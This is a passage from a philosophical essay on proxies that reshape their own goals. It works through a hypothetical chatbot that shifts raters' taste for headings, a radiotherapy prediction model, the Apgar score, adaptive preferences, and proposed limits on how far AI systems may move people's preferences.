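Bob's earlier self would have objected, which is a reason to judge the chatbot by the taste he had before it influenced him. That taste, for two headings, matters because it is the only one in the example that the chatbot did not help create, even if it is no wiser than his later tastes. Similarly, a company learns little about its product from full marks given by judges it trained. On this view, the final chatbot is wrong by two headings, and the shift in Bob's taste is the failure because it made that error look like a success.

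Critics will ask why that date matters. Dahler-Larsen (2015), in *The Evaluation Society*, challenges social critics who rely on the idea of an "authentic life before evaluation". The raters had no such starting point either, because they had already spent years reading web pages full of headings. A fixed date can also hold people back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants at the outset and then pursues it. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the user would later have questioned them.

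The best reply is that the company needs only a fair basis for comparison, not an authentic one. To judge this chatbot, it needs a taste that this chatbot has not influenced, ideally the one raters would have by now without it. Suppose a fashion in magazines would have moved their preference from two headings to three anyway. If raters responded to the chatbot in the same way, retraining would settle at six headings, so the chatbot would account for three of the four extra headings.

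That is a good way to measure influence, but influence is not always failure. Teachers change what their pupils like to read, and few people object. If four headings really do make advice easier to follow, judging it by a standard fixed at two would mean counting an improvement as a mistake.

### Parts of the goal that opinion cannot change

A goal such as good medical advice has several parts, and a proxy can fail on one of them whatever people have come to think. Readers decide whether they like the tone of an answer about a sprained ankle, but their opinion doesn't determine whether the ankle heals. Whether headings make the advice easier to follow is also at least partly a question of fact.

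A hypothetical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a proxy can still fail after it has shaped its goal. A hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. To reduce over-treatment, it decides to treat only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who benefited most.

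In an invented example, 30 of 50 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among 50 patients with fast-growing tumours, 25 survive with it and 15 without it. The new policy therefore causes ten more deaths within six months. Yet the model seems to have improved. A common test pairs a patient who survived with one who died, and counts how often the model predicted a better outlook for the survivor, with ties worth half. The model's score rises from 55% to 65% because the policy harmed patients for whom the model had already predicted a poor outcome.

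If the hospital's staff came to think that a good policy is one with accurate predictions, they would be pleased with theirs, but the ten patients would still have died. The chatbot can be judged in the same way, by whether people with serious ankle injuries see a doctor in time. It has failed if fewer of them do so after reading answers with four headings, but it has not failed in this sense if the headings make no difference to such outcomes.

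An opponent can object that even if survival is a fact, its importance is a matter of values. The hospital wanted to spare patients the side effects of treatment, and a dying person may reasonably prefer a few comfortable weeks to a longer, more painful time. People could come to give survival less weight, perhaps because of a scorecard. But a patient who chooses comfort over a longer life still needs to know how much time they would give up, and that figure doesn't depend on anyone's values. This answer supports the firmest verdicts of the four, but only in cases that involve such facts.

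### Judging how the taste changed

Suppose two groups of raters used to prefer answers with two headings and now prefer four. One group tried both styles and found four headings easier to scan. The company falsely told the other group that doctors recommend four. Both groups now have the same taste and get the same answers, with zero measured error. Yet most people would say that something went wrong only in the second group. On this view, the failure lies in how the raters' standard changed rather than in the standard they now hold.

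When a company lies to its raters, their choices become weaker evidence about which answers are good. A rater who picks an answer with four headings because the company misled her is repeating the company's own claim. It is fair to object that the lie is the company's wrongdoing and has nothing to do with whether the proxy works, since the reward model still predicts her choice as well as ever. But the company collects raters' choices to learn which answers are good, and predicting a misled rater's choice is less useful for that purpose.

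A second objection is harder to answer. Raters with full information and under no pressure could gradually come to prefer a style that leads some of them to miss a warning about fractures. Nothing would be wrong with how their taste changed, but people would still get hurt. So how the raters' taste changed can't be the only test, and that test also requires some account of which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable.

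### Where the verdicts differ

In each of these cases, raters' taste moves from two headings to four and measured error falls to zero.

| What else happened | By present taste | By original taste | By whether ankles heal | By how taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers got used to headings, and recovery stayed the same | No failure | Failure | No failure | Depends on whether habit is an acceptable cause |
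| Readers found that headings helped them recover | No failure | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| Readers knew that headings left less room for a fracture warning but came to prefer them, and more fractures went untreated | No failure | Failure | Failure | No failure |
| The company lied about what doctors recommend, and recovery stayed the same | No failure, unless readers would object on finding out | Failure | No failure | Failure |

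If we judge by present taste, nearly every change in this table is acceptable, and if we judge by original taste, none is, even the one that helped readers recover faster. Neither standard is much use alone for telling a good change from a bad one. The other two standards separate the cases, but applying them takes information that ratings don't contain, such as medical records and an account of what the company told people.

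### When pursuing a proxy hard ends badly

A common argument in AI safety is that a system which pursues a proxy hard enough will eventually damage the real goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the expected pattern, in which pursuing the proxy improves the true objective until the link between them breaks, and then makes it worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about very large errors to the same argument. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes several outcomes, from a proxy that stays informative while the goal reaches its maximum to one that drives the goal to its minimum. All of these versions require a fixed goal, because otherwise nobody could say whether it had gone up or down.

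Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* relies on weaker assumptions. It starts from an earlier theorem about a proxy that counts only some of the things that matter. Because resources are limited, a system that maximises the proxy eventually takes everything it can from whatever the proxy leaves out. The result is worse than the starting point if one of the neglected things matters so much that no gain elsewhere makes up for losing it. The argument requires only that people can rank some states of the world above others, not that they can put a number on how good each one is.

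In Neth's example, the value of the world is its happiness plus its beauty, and the two compete for resources:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the total is 6. A system that maximises only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. But if people gradually stop caring about beauty while this happens, they end up counting only happiness, and by that ranking the world has improved from 3 to about 4.25. Neth's condition then fails, because the proxy no longer leaves out anything people value. So even this weaker argument works only if people's ranking doesn't change.

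A goal that moves towards its proxy can close the gap between them. Some people say that assuming a fixed goal is generous, because if hard optimisation goes wrong for people with clear and settled values, it will surely go wrong for real people, whose values are vague. That seems right about vague values, but the argument doesn't cover values that move towards the proxy.

Other versions of the argument work even when tastes change. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, a user's taste is an average of an original taste and everything an algorithm has recommended so far. An algorithm scores well if its recommendations come close to what the user wants at the time. The developers' test gives the original taste the weight of 50 recommendations, but its true weight is only five. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that did best on the test scored 61,099 on it but only 986 with the real user.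 Another candidate would have scored 56,539 with the real user. The developers' choice did badly even when judged by the user's changing taste, because they misjudged how easily that taste would change.

A proxy can also fall further behind a moving goal, as it did when raters wanted 1.2 more headings for each one the chatbot used. Each retrained chatbot matches the taste that raters had just before its launch, but the launch then changes their taste again. Measured against what raters want at the time, the gap grows from 2 to 2.4 and then to 2.88. In the hospital example, the harm was ten deaths, which didn't depend on anyone's taste.

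None of this makes disaster likely in general. Neth's results concern the long run. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the system that ignores beauty leaves the world slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. The harm also depends on what the proxy leaves out. A chatbot that uses too many headings, for example, mostly wastes a little of its readers' time.

### The missing warning sign

Neth discusses using a proxy cautiously, by pursuing it, watching whether things get better or worse, and stopping when they get worse. Neth points out that this assumes people can tell the difference. In the example, anyone who had stopped caring about beauty would have seen steady improvement and kept going. The usual sign that a proxy is failing is a widening gap between the score and people's own judgement, and a change in their judgement can remove that sign.

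Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, thinks that wasted effort stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main way of judging a system. Braganza limits the goal in the model to what participants privately know about it, and cites many reports from people who feel that competition stops them doing their jobs properly. Such complaints are a useful warning, but they stop once people have fully adopted the proxy as their standard, as with law schools.

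Arguments about AI benchmarks show that people can still notice when a proxy fails. When a system passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often reply that the test doesn't measure what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics, arguing that they may be replacing a poor proxy while keeping the same goal. Like the critics of GLUE, they still judge systems by something other than the test.

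Statistical checks may not help either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match the outcomes they bring about and still be as poor as possible. Suppose a school tells every pupil their chance of passing an exam, and each pupil then passes with exactly that probability. If the school tells everyone 50%, half of them pass, so the forecast is right on average but can't identify who will pass. If it had told everyone 100%, they would all have passed and every forecast would have been correct. Someone who saw only the results of the 50% forecast couldn't tell this, and might conclude, in Perdomo's words, that the school had "just a great predictor".

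People outside the loop can sometimes supply the missing warning. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect an app's existing users, its potential users or both. In the worst case, the existing users "deceptively" fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A company whose raters all use its chatbot could measure an error of zero while people who have never used it still want two headings. Asking those people would reveal the difference, provided enough of them remain and they were initially similar to the raters.

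A gap that reappears does not prove harm, though. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks and the model's predictions will look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start acting on them, the model has not changed what happens to patients.

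This suggests that the chatbot company would do better to keep its first reward model, trained before launch, and test it on new ratings than to rely on its latest error. The first model would still predict that raters prefer two headings, when they would now prefer four. The company would learn that their taste had moved by two headings, but would still have to find out why and whether anyone was worse off.

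## When a changed standard is corruption and when it is legitimate

A company may find that its readers' taste has moved by two headings and still not know whether the change is bad. Standards often change for the better. For example, few people now think that a good teacher canes slow pupils. Sometimes a measurement helps bring about the improvement.

### A score that made doctors look at babies

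In the late 1940s, no specialist in an American delivery room was trained to care for the newborn. According to *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025), the obstetrician was busy with the rest of the labour, the anaesthetist was there for the mother, and the paediatrician was often elsewhere. Deaths in the first 24 hours stayed high. Doctors could not tell whether a baby born short of oxygen was ill, because oxygen levels vary widely among newborns.

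The anaesthetist Virginia Apgar began scoring babies one minute after birth, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Babies delivered by caesarean averaged 8.0 if the mother had a spinal anaesthetic and 5.0 if she had a general one. Mothers who had general anaesthetics may already have been in worse condition, but the gap gave doctors a reason to think that their methods could leave a baby limp and blue. Jackson gives Apgar much of the credit for making it seem absurd today to call a limp, blue baby normal.

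Ray, Haines and Grell (2024), in *Virginia Apgar (1909-1974)*, think the Apgar score saved countless lives. They cite no comparison with hospitals that did not use it, so how much it contributed to the later fall in deaths is uncertain. They do cite a study of 145,627 births which confirmed that low scores predict death. Apgar did not want the doctor who had delivered a baby to score it, because she had a strong impression that obstetricians gave higher scores than anyone else in the room.

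The Apgar score also had drawbacks. In his New Yorker article *The Score*, the surgeon Atul Gawande pointed out that the mother's pain, blood loss and recovery seem to count for little by comparison, because no score measures how she fares beyond whether she survives. Full marks for colour required a baby to be "pink", which describes many healthy Black babies badly. Jackson adds that people later misused the totals to predict individual children's intelligence.

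The change in the delivery room was partly in doctors' standards and partly in their factual beliefs. They had always thought a baby's death was a terrible outcome, but they learned that some babies they would have left alone were in danger. A changed standard is much easier to defend when it rests on a factual correction like that. A new taste in prose may not rest on any fact, so people need another way to judge it.

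### Asking the person, before or after

One possible test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand. This rules out what the recommender did to Bob, who would have refused to become a conspiracy theorist. It still allows change, because people often set out to alter their own tastes, as when someone takes a course on opera hoping to like it more.

But people can't always know in advance what they will come to value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman who decides against it may be unable to imagine what she is turning down.

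They also cite Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, who thinks a person should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and expected future selves value. This is sensible for someone who is about to change anyway, but less helpful when a system can cause the change. Bob's earlier self scores a conspiracy theory as negatively as his later self scores it positively, so giving the later self any extra weight favours showing it to him.

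The alternative is to ask the person afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* makes this one of its constraints on AI systems and calls it "reflective endorsement". When the person looks back at the end of a set period, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a limit. New parents mostly pass this test, as do doctors who learned to worry about blue babies, but so does Bob. A system does better on the test the more completely it converts people, so the test is nearly worthless on its own. The result may also depend on when the person is asked, since someone who is happy after a month can be sorry after a year.

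Both versions rely on the wrong person's approval when a standard mainly affects somebody else. The way obstetricians treated newborns mainly affected the newborns, so the obstetricians' approval, early or late, was never the most important consideration.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fox to argue against the idea that a fair outcome is whatever best satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, and Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, the change is unconscious and eases the discomfort of wanting something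 out of reach. Elster defines adaptive preferences only by how they arose, without making any claim about what is good for the fox.

Amartya Sen noticed something similar in people who live with long hardship and want only what seems feasible. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, goes further and lists central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be. She admits that many women in the past did not want some of these for themselves, and some still don't. To limit the paternalism, she asks governments to guarantee these options but leaves each woman free to decline them. With her list, people can identify which adapted preferences to distrust, which Elster's account doesn't let them do. But somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and a woman who disagrees with it will hear that her own preferences are a bad basis for policy.

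Adapting one's preferences to circumstances is often reasonable. A runner who can no longer race may come to love coaching, and it would be odd to tell her that she is deceiving herself. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and separates good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal of them. But that appraisal is made after the person has adapted, so the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour would probably approve of his own opinion.

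A more practical check is to make the abandoned goal attainable again and see whether people return to it. Suppose a law school's leaders lost interest in its access mission when the mission began to cost them money. A donor could guarantee the school's income for ten years, whatever its rank. If the leaders then took up the mission again, they had persuaded themselves not to want something they couldn't afford. If they didn't, they may really have changed their minds, or their indifference may have persisted out of habit.

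Sour grapes, where people devalue what they cannot have, is a more likely explanation for how rankings change people's standards than for how chatbots do. A reader who gradually comes to prefer answers with four headings can still get plain prose.

### Through reasons or round them

Most people accept a change of mind that comes from good arguments and object to one that comes from lies, flattery or wearing someone down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs that AI chatbots disempower their users, has a category for the second kind, "value judgment distortion". It covers cases where an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect her authentic values, as when she adopts its confident moral verdict without thinking critically. The paper counts correcting a factual error with evidence as resisting distortion.

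By this test, a change's legitimacy depends on how it happened, not how large it was. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is a large change in deeply held beliefs, but few people would call it manipulation if the AI persuaded participants with accurate evidence.

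The line is often blurred, though. Another experiment they cite found GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic facts about the person it was addressing. Its arguments may all have been sound, but it could choose among them to suit the listener. Many good changes also happen without any reasoning. Children learn to share long before they can follow an argument about fairness, and people come to love jazz by hearing a lot of it. If exposure never counted as a legitimate cause, hardly anyone's taste in music would be legitimate.

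The test also requires information that developers seldom collect. In the kidney experiment, some participants relied on fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired, in which case an AI should ignore the change, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers want future studies to record people's reasons for choosing as they did. A reward model trained only on which answers raters picked can't distinguish raters who were persuaded from raters who were worn down.

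### Chess for candy

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who would rather have candy. He gives the child candy for playing and more for winning. As long as candy is all the child wants, it makes sense to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time want to excel at chess itself. A child who cheats after that "will be defeating not me, but himself or herself."

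MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige external goods, because there are always ways to get them without taking part in a particular practice. Internal goods come only from taking part in it. *Missing the point?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Edinburgh, lists tactical awareness and strategic imagination as internal goods of chess. In MacIntyre's other example, portrait painting, the internal goods are excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

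On this view, a new standard corrupts a practice when it replaces internal goods with external ones. The Texarkana contractors, who taught children the answers to the test, are like the child who cheats at chess for candy. The view also explains how a crude score can do good. Candy got the child to play chess, much as climbing grades got Nguyen to try harder routes. Keith Breen, in a passage that *On MacIntyre* reproduces, notes that MacIntyre thinks external goods are real goods and that every practice needs some of them to last. Wanting money therefore doesn't by itself make a law school corrupt.

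But practitioners usually decide what the internal goods are, and they can be wrong. Obstetricians in 1949 had demanding standards, but Apgar, an anaesthetist, used a scoring sheet to show what those standards left out. A follower of MacIntyre could answer that healthy newborns had always been part of the point of obstetrics, and that Apgar helped doctors see it. That seems to me exactly as plausible as the matching claim about speech recognition, that transcribing words correctly was always the point.

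 The distinction gives people something useful to argue about, but it doesn't settle the argument.

### Whether people can leave, and where they could go

People who disagree about headings can still agree that readers should be able to turn them off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) builds on this idea, arguing that the more a system can shape what people want, the less their purchases and engagement prove about their welfare. Such a system therefore needs stronger safeguards, including disclosure, ways to contest and reverse its influence, and independent measures of well-being.

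Bob, however, could close the app any evening and doesn't want to. Some good changes are also impossible to reverse. People who have learned to read, for example, can't go back to seeing a page as a pattern of shapes. Reversibility works best as a safeguard, which matters more when people are less certain that a change is good. *Constructive Alignment* takes roughly this view, and would have an AI system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

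People also need an alternative before they can leave. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that training on human feedback combines people's preferences through a kind of hidden vote, which loses the range of opinion. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people consult similar systems and make the same mistakes.

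Tomašev and colleagues cite a formula that shows why this could matter. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their guesses. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, but their average guess is 11, with a squared error of only 1. If an adviser then persuades both to guess 13, their average squared error falls from 10 to 9, but the group's squared error rises from 1 to 9.

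This argument applies only to questions with a right answer, and even on those, agreement can be progress. Doctors lost nothing of value when they stopped disagreeing about whether blue babies were in danger. Variety can also hide manipulation, since a system that pushed each user towards a different extreme would make society more varied.

### How far may an AI system move people?

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on influence that doesn't require anyone to say which preferences are best. It compares a person's preferences, written θ, with what they would have been under some baseline:

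Δ(t) = d(average θ at time t with the system, average θ at time t under the baseline)

Here d is a measure of distance. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a total budget for influence over the whole period, and δ (delta) is a cap at each step.

In the headings example, raters would have kept wanting two headings without the chatbot. With it, they wanted 2, 3, 3.5 and then 3.75, so the gaps are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which add up to 4.25. With a budget of 5, the company would exceed it at the next retraining, when the total reaches 6.125. The sum grows as long as a gap lasts, so any permanent change will eventually exhaust the budget, even one that everybody welcomes.

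The cap has two faults, both of which look easy to repair. It is supposed to limit how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 2, raters could go from wanting two headings to wanting four in one round, and the company would still comply. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare preferences with those of the previous round. The cap also uses averages, so a system that was equally likely to leave a reader wanting no headings or four would score the same as one that left her wanting two.

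Choosing the baseline for measuring the change is harder. When a magazine fashion also influenced the raters and they ended up wanting six headings, that was four more than they originally wanted, but three more than they would have wanted without the chatbot. If the company compares them with users of a rival chatbot who want five, the difference is one. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline open, and suggests minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education.

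A company that chose for itself would have an obvious reason to pick the rival. Users are poorly placed to choose afterwards, because their own judgement may have changed. An outside body could set the baseline before launch, so that nobody could choose it to suit the results. Somebody would still have to measure it, though, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* casts doubt on whether an AI-free human baseline still exists. Even people who never use a chatbot read AI-written text in emails and the news.

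Sometimes the baseline is bad. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that leaving people alone is an inadequate baseline when their existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence. Apgar would also have failed a strict version of the test if the baseline was the delivery room before she introduced her score.

### The danger of standing still

Developers could try to avoid manipulating anyone by learning what people value today and holding to it. Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to show what this could cost. Each person has an assistant that keeps a record of her values. Conditions in the world change, and with them the values that would serve her best. At each step she moves a fraction w of the way towards those best values, by learning from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's record, because she relies on it. The record moves a fraction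 λ of the way towards her current values. If the best values move at a steady speed v, hers end up trailing behind by

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Take v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. With no influence from the assistant, the lag is 0.04. It doubles to 0.08 with α at 0.1 and reaches 0.24 with α at 0.5, even though the assistant has no agenda in this model and only reflects the person's own past back to her. Faster updating removes most of the harm. With α at 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag from 0.08 to 0.048.

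She may also get no warning, because in the model her use of the assistant depends on how well it matches her, not on how well either fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The slowdown can also spread if institutions follow public opinion. When they follow it as fast as people learn, society changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, or a third if people use assistants with α equal to λ.

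*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a related danger, that the feedback loop between language models and their users will eventually make some ideas, including false ones, dominant and persistent.

The argument against keeping a standard fixed holds only if the world is changing for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and that an anchor could protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights. Whether the lag of 0.08 is harmful or beneficial therefore depends on the direction of the change.

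Limits on influence need not lock a person's values in, provided that the baseline changes over time. If the baseline is what she would have come to value without the assistant, holding her back also counts as influence. In the example, her values would trail by 0.04 without the assistant and by 0.08 with it, so the formula gives a gap of 0.04. Only a baseline fixed at one date would reward an assistant for keeping her values the same.

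In the model, people's standards also become more alike the more strongly they influence each other. Suppose two people's circumstances call for values of +1 and −1. If they influence each other as strongly as experience influences them, they settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, and if ten times as strongly, at about +0.05 and −0.05. Their personal assistants don't change where they settle, because each assistant's values eventually match its user's. But in an extension of the model, a single set of values chosen by the developer pulls everyone towards the centre even when people hardly influence each other.

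### Three changed standards

How these tests work in practice depends on the details of each case. Suppose the leaders of an access law school, after years of financial pressure, sincerely believe that a good school is a highly ranked one, and they drop the school's mission. Or suppose a writer who has used a chatbot for a year now finds her old prose clumsy and prefers the chatbot's. In a third case, speech-recognition researchers, who used to argue about theories of language, now judge one another's systems by the share of words transcribed correctly.

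| Test | Law school | Writer | Research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self approve? | No | Unclear | Some researchers yes, many linguists no |
| Does the later self approve? | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Is it free of sour grapes? | Probably not | Yes | Not for those who had to conform to publish |
| Did it come through reasons? | Mostly through pressure | Mostly through exposure | Partly, through a fair contest |
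| Does it serve internal goods? | No, mainly money and prestige | Only if she says what she means better | Yes, as far as the score tracks good transcription |
| Can people revise it or leave? | Only at a high price | Easily | With difficulty |
| Do other standards survive? | If other schools keep the mission | Not if most writers do the same | Barely |

The law school does badly on nearly every test, and Bob also passes the only one it clearly passes. The applicants it now rejects have the most at stake, but its leaders considered them in neither their earlier nor their later opinion. If most students like them whom it used to admit had left with large debts and failed the bar exam, the school might have been right to stop admitting them, though for a reason unrelated to its rank.

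The tests give conflicting results for the writer. Her taste changed through exposure, but so did most of her other tastes, and she can go back to her old style whenever she likes. It is hard to see what she has done wrong or how anyone has wronged her. The company's position is different because its chatbot may be moving millions of writers in the same direction. Even if each writer's taste changed legitimately, the loss of variety could be a good reason to object to the product.

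Whether the research field's change of standard was legitimate depends on the period. The first contests gave researchers good reason to change their minds, because the statistical systems won. Once conferences came to expect record scores, researchers who doubted the standard could no longer easily work by another one. Conferences could restore that choice and still keep the benchmark, for instance by also accepting papers that show how little data a method needs.
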